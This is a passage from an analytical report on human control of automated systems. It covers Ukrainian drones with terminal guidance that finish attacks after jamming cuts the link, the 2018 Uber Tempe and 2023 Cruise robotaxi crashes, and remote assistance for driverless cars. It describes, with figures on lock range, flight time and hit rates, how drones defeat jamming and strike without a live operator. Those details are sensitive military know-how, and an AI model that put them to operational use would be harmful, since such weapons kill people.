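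The two remarks may be compatible. White may mean that the pilot orders each shot and the aircraft then prepares and releases the missile by itself. In that case, the pilot would decide just before actuation, and automation would replace only the mechanical steps that follow. But "parameters" could also mean an area, a type of target and a period of time, with the aircraft firing when its sensors find a match within those limits. The pilot would then only have set the parameters, and Article 36 argued in 2013 that this was not enough for human control.

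The statement's unqualified promise about human release supports the narrower reading. But it is a statement of policy, and the published test results do not show whether the aircraft can physically fire without a new order from its operator. Testers could find out by giving an aircraft a target that meets every parameter, withholding the order to fire, and checking whether it still launches the missile.

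A separate order for each shot would also require a pilot with time to think about it. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned in December 2026 that cognitive load was already "literally overwhelming" operators. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey wants the person who makes lethal decisions to have an interface as intuitive as a phone's. A simple display would help a pilot who is also flying his own fighter. But software would filter what the display shows, and a pilot who sees only a symbol marked "hostile" has little more information than the Patriot crews had.

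## Drones that finish an attack after the operator's link is lost

An operator can approve or stop an attack only while the link to the weapon works, and in Ukraine jammers often cut that link. The most common strike drone there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives, which a pilot flies into the target while watching its camera feed. In July 2024, an official told Reuters that most Ukrainian FPV units were hitting their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. The Christian Science Monitor, which carried the report, added that jammers once reserved for the most valuable equipment had spread to trenches and ordinary vehicles.

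A jammer beside the target disrupts the pilot's signal more as the drone approaches. Hills and the curve of the Earth can also block the signal when the drone flies low. The Hornet, an American-designed drone, communicates through a Starlink antenna that can lose its satellites in a steep dive, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose contact just before impact, when an order to abort would matter most.

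One remedy is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which leaves the pilot in control until impact. The other is terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the video and software steers the drone onto it whether or not the link holds.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack, on warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The pilot and his navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed on a building, and the pilot flicked a switch. The drone lost its link on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had harmed anyone.

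### From the cursor to the explosion

The newspaper also watched a test of Underdog, a guidance module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells to drone makers. The pilot slid a square cursor over a moving car, and a window opened with a steadied close-up. He selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controls, and the drone dived at the car. In combat, the sequence would go like this:

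| Stage | What happens | Function | What the pilot can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | The pilot puts the cursor on an object and looks at the close-up | Targeting | Choose something else or fly home |
| Lock-on | The pilot selects pixel lock | Command | Take back control |
| Pursuit with a link | The software steers the drone towards the object | Actuation of the motors | Take back control |
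| Pursuit without a link | The software keeps steering | Actuation of the motors | Nothing |
| Impact | The charge explodes | Actuation of the weapon | Nothing |

The pilot is in the loop at the start of the flight, on the loop after lock-on, and out of the loop once the link fails. During the test, he saved the car each time by taking back control at the last moment, which he could not have done without a link.

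If the drone needed a separate arming signal after lock-on, jamming could block the signal and the drone would arrive with its charge unarmed. The pilot must therefore arm the charge earlier, while the link still works, or let the drone arm itself. A pilot who arms the charge and then locks on sends two separate messages, as the American safety guidance recommends, but may have sent both half a minute before the charge explodes.

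In this test, the drone could lock on to an object without any check of what it was. When the pilot turned the drone round, the cursor briefly indicated that he could lock on to the van he was sitting in.

### One object or a whole area

Pixel lock only follows an object that a person has already picked out. The software finds the marked patch in each new video frame and steers towards it, and does not need to identify what the patch shows. A drone that searches for a target needs recognition software, which compares the camera image with stored examples to determine whether anything in view belongs to a class such as "truck". If pixel lock fails, the drone loses its object or drifts onto a neighbouring one, whereas a recognition failure can result in an attack on something that no person ever looked at.

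Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divide an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing, and argue that it matters which of these steps a machine performs. They consider it "much less fraught" for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than to find one on its own.

Some systems fall in between:

- X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained software to look for a stationary target such as an oil-storage tank and hit it without a pilot, according to The New York Times. An oil tank stays where it is, so a person can choose it days in advance.
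- Ukraine's defence ministry describes long-range drones that compare the ground below with stored satellite images to find their way, then identify military equipment on the final approach (Euromaidan Press (2026)).
- An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator who guides a drone to an area, where it searches for the target by itself after losing contact. He warned that a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

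In the last example, the person has chosen a place and a type of target, and the drone chooses which object to attack. Something similar can happen when a drone loses sight of a marked vehicle and searches for it again, because it may find a different vehicle.

How well the software makes that choice depends on its training images. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software can capture fixed targets without an operator in an emergency. Its makers cite more than 800,000 training frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would be less than ten hours of film and ask whether it is enough. The comparison is rough, since well-chosen stills can show far more variety than consecutive frames, but a large number of images does not by itself show that the software will recognise a tank under netting.

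### Thirty-two seconds

Suppose that a pilot locks a drone onto a parked vehicle and that the link fails 800 metres out. The numbers are illustrative. At 25 metres a second, the drone needs

t = d/v = 800/25 = 32 seconds

to reach the vehicle, and nobody can abort the attack during that time. With a working link, a pilot who takes two seconds to notice a problem and react could still call off the attack until the drone was 50 metres away.

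If the vehicle drives directly away from the drone at 10 metres a second, the gap closes at 15 metres a second. The pursuit then lasts 53 seconds and ends more than half a kilometre from where the pilot last saw the vehicle. Flight time also depends on the lock range. NORDA's early modules could lock on from 400 metres, which is 16 seconds of flight at the drone's speed of 25 metres a second. By summer 2025, the company had extended the range to 2,000 metres, or 80 seconds.

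Several things could happen in 32 seconds that would have made the pilot abort:

- A passer-by walks up to the vehicle. At 1.5 metres a second, someone who was 48 metres away at the start is now beside it.
- The crew climb out with their hands up.
- The vehicle pulls into a street full of people.
- It passes behind a lorry, and the software follows the lorry.
- Headquarters calls to say that the vehicle belongs to a neighbouring unit.

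Only the fourth case is a fault in the guidance. In the others, the drone does what its makers intended, and better tracking software would not help.

The designer has to decide in advance what the drone does when the link goes:

| Response | If the target is still the right one | If something has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Turn away | The target survives, and the enemy has learned that a jammer stops the attack | Nobody near the target is hurt, but a drone with a live charge has to come down somewhere |
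| Self-destruct | The target survives and the drone is lost | The people at the target are safe, but the blast and debris may hit whoever is underneath |
| Continue | The drone probably hits the target | The drone probably hits it anyway |

All three could satisfy the 2007 American precept on lost links, since each is predictable. Some drones can turn back. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone made by KrattWorks can find its position from landmarks, then either return home or fly on until the satellite signal comes back, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

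Armies have an obvious reason to prefer that the drone continue its attack. If jamming cuts the link in 500 of 1,000 attacks, and the operator would have called off 1 per cent of those, turning away would prevent five wrong strikes but give up 495 right ones. An army under invasion will rarely accept that trade, although people near those five targets might want it to.

A compromise is to let the drone finish only if the link fails late in the attack. If it could fly for at most ten seconds without the link, it could complete an attack from 250 metres away but would have to turn away at 800. The enemy could still defeat it with a stronger jammer that cuts the link earlier, so the limit would make the drone less effective. Negotiators at the United Nations have discussed legal limits on how long and over what area a weapon may operate by itself, which on a drone like this one would amount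 to a timer.

### How many drones, and how often they hit

Terminal guidance is in regular use, but most figures on how widely it is used come from its sellers and buyers. The Bumblebee's manufacturer claimed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots told The New York Times that they had flown thousands more since. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, though these have not necessarily all been used in attacks. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

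In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* claimed that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry gave no starting number, so the rise could be from 100 strikes to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. Part of the rise reflects an increase in hits by drones of all kinds. Ministry totals in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026) show verified hits growing from about 105,800 in January to 252,460 in August, or 2.4 times. If the two counts are comparable, the share of hits that used AI guidance grew about fourfold. According to The New York Times, drones under full human control were still far more numerous at the end of 2025 and caused most battlefield wounds.

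The most frequently quoted hit rate, 80 per cent, began as a forecast by an official who told Reuters in 2024 that AI-operated FPV drones could reach around that figure. In October 2025, an article for the US Army War College (Kirichenko, 2025) said AI had already raised hit rates from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. These numbers match the official's so closely that they may well come from him, in which case nobody had measured the 80 per cent rate.

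CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank in March 2025, estimated that strikes with such guidance were three to four times as likely to succeed as strikes without it. If guided drones hit 80 per cent of the time, drones without the guidance would hit 20 to 27 per cent of the time. That is lower than the official's figure for most units but plausible for inexperienced pilots or heavy jamming. DroneXL (2026), a trade site summarising the newspaper's investigation, gives a figure of more than 70 per cent for the drones from Schmidt's ventures but does not make clear who measured it.

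The ministry's September trial had clearer rules. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off the controls. Six of seven companies passed by hitting at least twice in three attempts. This is encouraging but weak evidence of a high hit rate, because a module that hits on half its attempts would have a 50% chance of passing. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that the drone had to acquire the vehicle "independently", which leaves unclear whether a pilot marked it first. That matters little when the scenario has only one target vehicle, but it would matter on a road with civilian traffic.

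Soldiers are less enthusiastic about AI targeting than the ministry is. A frontline pilot told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Technicians interviewed by The New York Times called AI-guided weapons brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that AI drones had not yet revolutionized the battlefield.

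These views are compatible with the higher hit rates. Software can do much better than a pilot who has lost the video feed and still do worse than a good pilot with a clear one. A pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) described hitting what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away and said his team could not have done so without the additional guidance. Pilots may also reserve the lock for targets they can see well, which would raise the hit rate. A fair comparison would need the same targets, the same jamming and a count of every launch, and none of the published figures meets that standard.

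The best evidence that the guidance works at all is a video feed that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which locked onto its target and continued after losing its signal, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* reported. Russia is developing similar weapons, including the Tyuvik drone, which its developers say homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it.

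### Reports of drones that choose for themselves

The best-known case is from Libya. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites a 2021 report by a UN expert panel for the claim that autonomous drones tracked and attacked retreating forces there. It also describes the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as able to find and attack people without constant human guidance. But a weapon that can select targets may also have a mode in which a person selects them, and the wreckage looks the same either way. Investigators would need the operator's commands or the drone's log to establish what happened. Even with access to the crews, the inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns left some doubt about which mode one battery was using.

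Reports from Ukraine are also unclear. According to The New York Times, no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, but some could identify targets without human involvement at the end of a flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in 2026 that people were still significantly involved in the use of every system, especially in choosing targets. Both accounts could be right if people choose the area and the type of target, and Zhluktenko counts that as choosing the target. The Hornet can reportedly identify targets by itself before striking, but the exact role of its AI is very difficult to establish, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

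The American analyst Rob Lee said in December 2026 that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, and that automatic target recognition still made many errors, which in a city can easily kill civilians (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026, citing the BBC). Campaigners say that drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not widely, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). That seems a fair summary, although "independently" could also describe a drone that follows a target its pilot has marked. The capability is fairly well documented, but cases in which a drone demonstrably picked out and killed a person whom no one had chosen are not.

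### Whether the decision ends at lock-on

Defenders of terminal guidance can argue that the human decision was complete when the pilot locked on. He saw a particular object, judged it to be a legitimate target, started the attack, and can answer for it. This meets Article 36's demand for control over an individual attack about as well as an ordinary shot does. An artillery shell can spend half a minute in the air, and nobody says the gunners lost control because they could not call it back. The pilot also saw his target seconds before committing, which many gunners never do. Without guidance, a jammed drone would still be dangerous, because it would crash somewhere with its explosives aboard.

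Armies have also used homing weapons for decades. Wood and colleagues list anti-radar missiles such as the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, the Brimstone anti-tank missile, and an anti-ship missile that can pick out a particular vessel in a group. They conclude that the problems of "last mile" autonomy are mostly ordinary ones of reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. These precedents support that conclusion less than they seem to, because a missile that picks one ship from a group is choosing among objects, which makes it closer to the searching drone than to pixel lock. A better comparison for pixel lock is a missile that the operator locks onto a tank he can see and then fires.

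The opposing argument is that the pilot's control ends when the link is lost, because the drone then no longer meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. If children appeared beside the vehicle, the pilot would want to stop, but the drone would continue. The comparison with a shell is also flawed, because gunners choose where a shell will land and can examine that place beforehand, while a drone chasing a vehicle strikes wherever the vehicle has gone. In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly contrasted the predictable path of a bullet with autonomous weapons that can be unpredictable.

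The first argument is convincing when the target is a tank in an open field and the drone is a few seconds from impact. What the pilot last saw is still accurate when the drone hits, so the lost link deprives him of little he would have used. The argument gets weaker as the flight lengthens, and it fails if the tank can reach a village before the drone reaches it, because the strike then lands somewhere the pilot did not assess. It does not cover a drone that searches for its own target, since no person has chosen what it attacks.

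Longer lock ranges therefore have a drawback that the makers' figures don't show. With the same camera, a vehicle 2,000 metres away looks a fifth as wide on the screen as one at 400 metres, so the pilot has less detail to base the decision on. At the same speed, the drone also takes five times as long to reach the vehicle, which leaves more time for the decision to go out of date.

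## Driverless cars: the Uber and Cruise crashes and remote assistance

A driverless car can usually stop, whereas a drone that loses its link may have no harmless option. In the United States in 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road but did not brake hard for her. The opposite failure happened there in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman and stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath.

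### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

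| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not into the car's path | Kept its speed |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Kept its speed |
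| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Registered an emergency and held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gently |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object with no past movement even though she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough to build a record, the software predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's training prepared operators for people who did so.

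The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### One second without brakes

Uber's software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. It then suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as its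 limits allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

A rough calculation shows what these limits cost. When the system registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The distance a car needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration:

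- at Uber's limit of 7 m/s²: 19.3²/14 = about 27 metres
- at the 9 m/s² that police found the car could manage on that road: 19.3²/18 = about 21 metres

With full braking, the car could in theory have stopped just short of her, although real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Even at Uber's braking limit, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18. But Uber also allowed braking to build up by only 5 m/s² each second, and at that rate the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would have achieved little unless Uber also relaxed the limit on build-up. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast.

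The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car's emergency brake would have avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent test on a closed track also found that the standard car would have avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

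Uber had separated detection from actuation and relied on a person to act on what the car detected. That can work if the person knows when they have to act. In Tempe, the car did not alert the operator when it registered the emergency and suppressed its brakes, 1.2 seconds before the impact. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably have been too late as well. Volvo's disabled system would have warned her 2.5 seconds before the impact.

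### The operator's share

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the collision. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She knew that handling emergencies was her job, but she had no signal that night that one had begun.

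But the investigators also blamed Uber. In autumn 2017, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the video, even though its few checks had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in under a year. Like the Patriot crews, these operators had to watch a machine that almost always worked. The finding against the operator seems fair, but Uber had removed the other safeguards that could have made up for her inattention.

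When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and stopped suppressing emergency braking by its own system. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

### San Francisco, October 2023

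In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the second crash from two reports commissioned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a San Francisco street against the signal and was caught in the middle by oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

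The robotaxi had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her, the paths the robotaxi predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. The robotaxi could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it sent the command to brake about half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel.

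The car then stopped for about a twentieth of a second. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which Cruise had programmed the car to pull over to the kerb. The car drove off at up to 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the car moved because its software had misidentified where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop. The woman survived with severe injuries.

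The car could have dragged her up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her body obstructed a wheel, which spun, and the software treated the spin as a fault in the car's movement. This readiness check ended the dragging. The software still had not identified anyone under the car, although one camera had her legs in view throughout.

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

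The remote staff saw what had happened, but Cruise's managers did not hear about it from them. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the first company-wide notice of the dragging was a message at 3:45 the next morning. An engineer had found the evidence in data from the Arizona centre. By then, Cruise's press team had drafted a statement that the car stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

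Later that day, Cruise's staff tried to brief officials by playing them a video of the crash, but the connections often failed. They did not mention the dragging in the first meetings with state and federal regulators, although more than 100 employees knew about it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel found poor judgement but no evidence of intentional deception. However, Cruise and General Motors were its clients, and it did not interview the regulators.

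### When the safe state requires a dangerous movement

Engineers call the goal of a manoeuvre like Cruise's pull-over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this name overstates the meaning of the term, which is only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the standard defining it excludes safety from its scope. The Cruise car had already stopped before it pulled over, so it left one stationary state for another that its designers generally considered better.

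They had reasons to prefer pulling over to the kerb. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. Even on a slow city street, a stopped car can block a fire engine. Cruise's cars had already been heavily criticised for getting stranded in traffic, and Koopman suggests this may have encouraged the company to make them move out of the way quickly.

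A collision gives a driverless car a reason to pull over, but it also makes the car's information less reliable. In San Francisco, the woman was so close to the car that its bodywork partly hid her from the laser sensors, which weakened the evidence that pulling over was safe. On a street with a 25 mph limit, waiting a minute before moving would probably have caused at most a traffic jam.

Moving to a safe state is therefore dangerous when the car has reason to doubt the information it must act on, and when staying put would do little harm. Koopman's remedy works as an interlock, under which the car should not move after a crash until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath it. A short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption. The rule would need an exception for fast roads and level crossings, where waiting could kill the passengers.

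Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has not adopted the second part of this remedy. It told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that an alert asking staff to confirm a collision should reach them in about a tenth of a second, but that the car will pull over "with or without this confirmation". The letter does not describe what the car checks before it moves, and those checks may be much better than Cruise's were.

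### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes the car. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, and the car's own system decides whether and how to act on it. Companies insist on the difference because it determines how much they depend on the radio link. If the link fails, a remotely driven car loses its driver, but a remotely assisted car still has its own system to drive it.

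When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of human agents. An agent might confirm whether the car is empty, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the problem before the agent answers. It can also reject the agent's advice or delay acting on it. In an example Waymo gives, a car postponed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter the proposed path.

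Several companies described their arrangements in letters to Markey, who represents Massachusetts. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck from a distance. Others allow more:

| Company | What the remote person can do | What steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when the truck asks | The truck's system |
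| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one that the vehicle proposes | The vehicle's system, which can refuse |
| Waymo, ordinary agents | Answer a question or suggest a path | The car's system, which can refuse |
| Waymo, senior US team | Prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles | The car, at the team's prompting |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | The car's system, or the remote person during direct control |

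Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Tesla allows remote driving, but only from a standstill and after the car's own system has granted access.

With remote assistance, the machine handles actuation, but it is harder to say who gives the command. For example, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice, but this one did not.

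This is a general weakness of the car's veto. A car can reject a path with a cyclist in it because it can detect the cyclist. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because it could not work out the answer itself. The advice then works as permission, and a mistaken "go ahead" ends the pause that was keeping everyone safe. The roles are reversed from the case of the tank commander with the green lamp, who pressed a button because a machine instructed him to.

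### What the companies disclosed in 2026

The day after Markey wrote to the companies, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) described concern from both Markey, a Democrat, and Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman. Waymo later said that about half its agents are in the Philippines and that the senior team that handles crashes is entirely in the United States. None of the other six companies that Markey questioned uses overseas staff.

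All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public cannot judge those claims without the figure.

The staffing figures do allow a rough upper limit for Waymo. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, and more than four million miles of driving a week. Even if every agent worked without a pause, they could give each mile no more than

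70 × 7 × 24 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 4,000,000 miles = about 11 seconds.

At an average of 20 mph, a mile takes three minutes, so agents could be attending to a car for at most about 6 per cent of its journey. They therefore cannot be secretly driving it for most of each trip, but they could be giving it frequent advice, because a session usually lasts only seconds. Even one request for help every mile would be consistent with these figures.

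The companies also reported different delays on the link. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) from its American centres and 250 from those abroad. May Mobility's delay is usually between 100 and 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. Information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to Motional's staff and 80 in the other direction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard on what delay is acceptable for remote assistance.

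The delay matters more when a remote driver steers the car than when the car steers itself with remote advice. At 25 mph, a car travels about 1.1 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds that a message takes from the Philippines. If a remote driver is reacting to a child in the road, that metre could determine whether the car hits the child. It hardly matters when an agent needs several seconds to study a picture and answer, provided that the car checks the road again before acting. Tesla's speed limit helps because a slower car travels less far during the delay. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph but nearly 9 metres at 65 mph.

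Markey's objection about driving licences is stronger than his objection about distance. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences. Waymo trains them on local American road rules, but no American authority has tested them on those rules. An agent has to know rules such as the duty to stop for a school bus from memory, because the picture on the screen does not explain them. However, it is not publicly known whether the agent in the school bus case was overseas, and an American could have made the same mistake.

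Unlike the operator in Tempe, remote assistants do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours, because the car contacts them when it needs help. But they can help only when the car detects a problem. The Cruise car detected no need for help before it pulled over by itself, and Uber's software did not register an emergency until the last two seconds before the crash.

### A driver, a licensed company or a remote operator

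Lawmakers have to decide who must be able to intervene, and who answers for the result if nobody does.

One option is to keep a driver in the car who takes over when asked. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. When such a system asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop. During that time it must still handle emergencies, braking if necessary. The Uber operator had 0.2 seconds, and her car would not brake hard on its own. Ten seconds is enough time to look up and understand the road, so the UN rule gives drivers a much more realistic job than catching a rare error at once.

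Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for self-driving cars with and without a "user-in-charge", a new legal role for a person who sits where they could take control but is not driving. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, until the car has signalled them to take over and given them time to do so. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. In both cases, a separate company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car drives. In 2025, the government expected the whole scheme to be working in the second half of 2027.

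Under the Act, a car does not count as driving autonomously if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A test car like Uber's would therefore not qualify, and the person watching it could not claim the immunity. This definition stops a company from calling a car self-driving while relying on someone's quick reactions for safety. A remote operator who watches the road and is ready to brake would count as a monitor, but an agent who only answers questions probably would not.

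The United States has no equivalent national scheme. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for letting companies choose whether to submit safety assessments of their test vehicles, and recommended making the assessments compulsory. It also criticised Arizona for not requiring companies to have a safety plan approved before testing.

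By 2026, companies had to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. States regulate some of what federal rules leave out. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey in a letter that California's motor vehicle department issues permits for driverless cars, a second agency regulates paid rides, and state rules cover the training of remote staff. Zoox operates under a federal exemption that expressly allows it to use remote guidance.

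Koopman believes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that one could have prevented the dragging. That is very likely, since almost anyone in the car would have felt the impact and braked. But the safety driver in the Uber car did not prevent that collision. A person in the car is most useful when something has obviously happened and they have time to respond, and least useful as a last-second backup for brakes that the designers have switched off.

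Making a licensed company responsible avoids depending on one person's attention, and a regulator can stop the whole fleet, as California did with Cruise. But the regulator needs the company to be open about what went wrong, and Cruise wasn't. Requiring a remote operator would at least give an injured person or a police officer somebody to talk to. In San Francisco, rescuers used the car's communication link to ask the Arizona staff to keep it still. However, a remote operator is a weaker way to prevent collisions than either of the other two, because the operator gets involved late and sees only what the cameras send.

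The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff and for delays on the link, and would require companies to report on their use of these staff. The reporting requirement looks the most useful, because without knowing how often staff intervene and how often their advice is wrong, a regulator could not tell whether a rule on delay or location had made anyone safer.

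### Why brakes differ from triggers

For most of the weapons discussed so far, failing to act is safer than acting wrongly. Uber treated emergency braking similarly, holding it back until a person or a second check had confirmed the need. The one-second delay, which would have been a sensible precaution on a gun, removed the protection of emergency braking from a car travelling at 43 mph.

The calculation about firing on doubtful Patriot tracks also applies to braking. If failing to brake for a real person is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds about 1 per cent. A mistaken interception kills an aircrew, but a car that brakes for a shadow can release its brakes a moment later, so there is little reason to wait for human approval before braking and good reason not to.

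False stops still carry a risk. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Tempe, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these to unnecessary braking, but they show that a following driver may hit a car that slows unexpectedly. The number of false alarms could matter a good deal on a fast road, and Uber's later experience at 25 mph does not show how many there would be.

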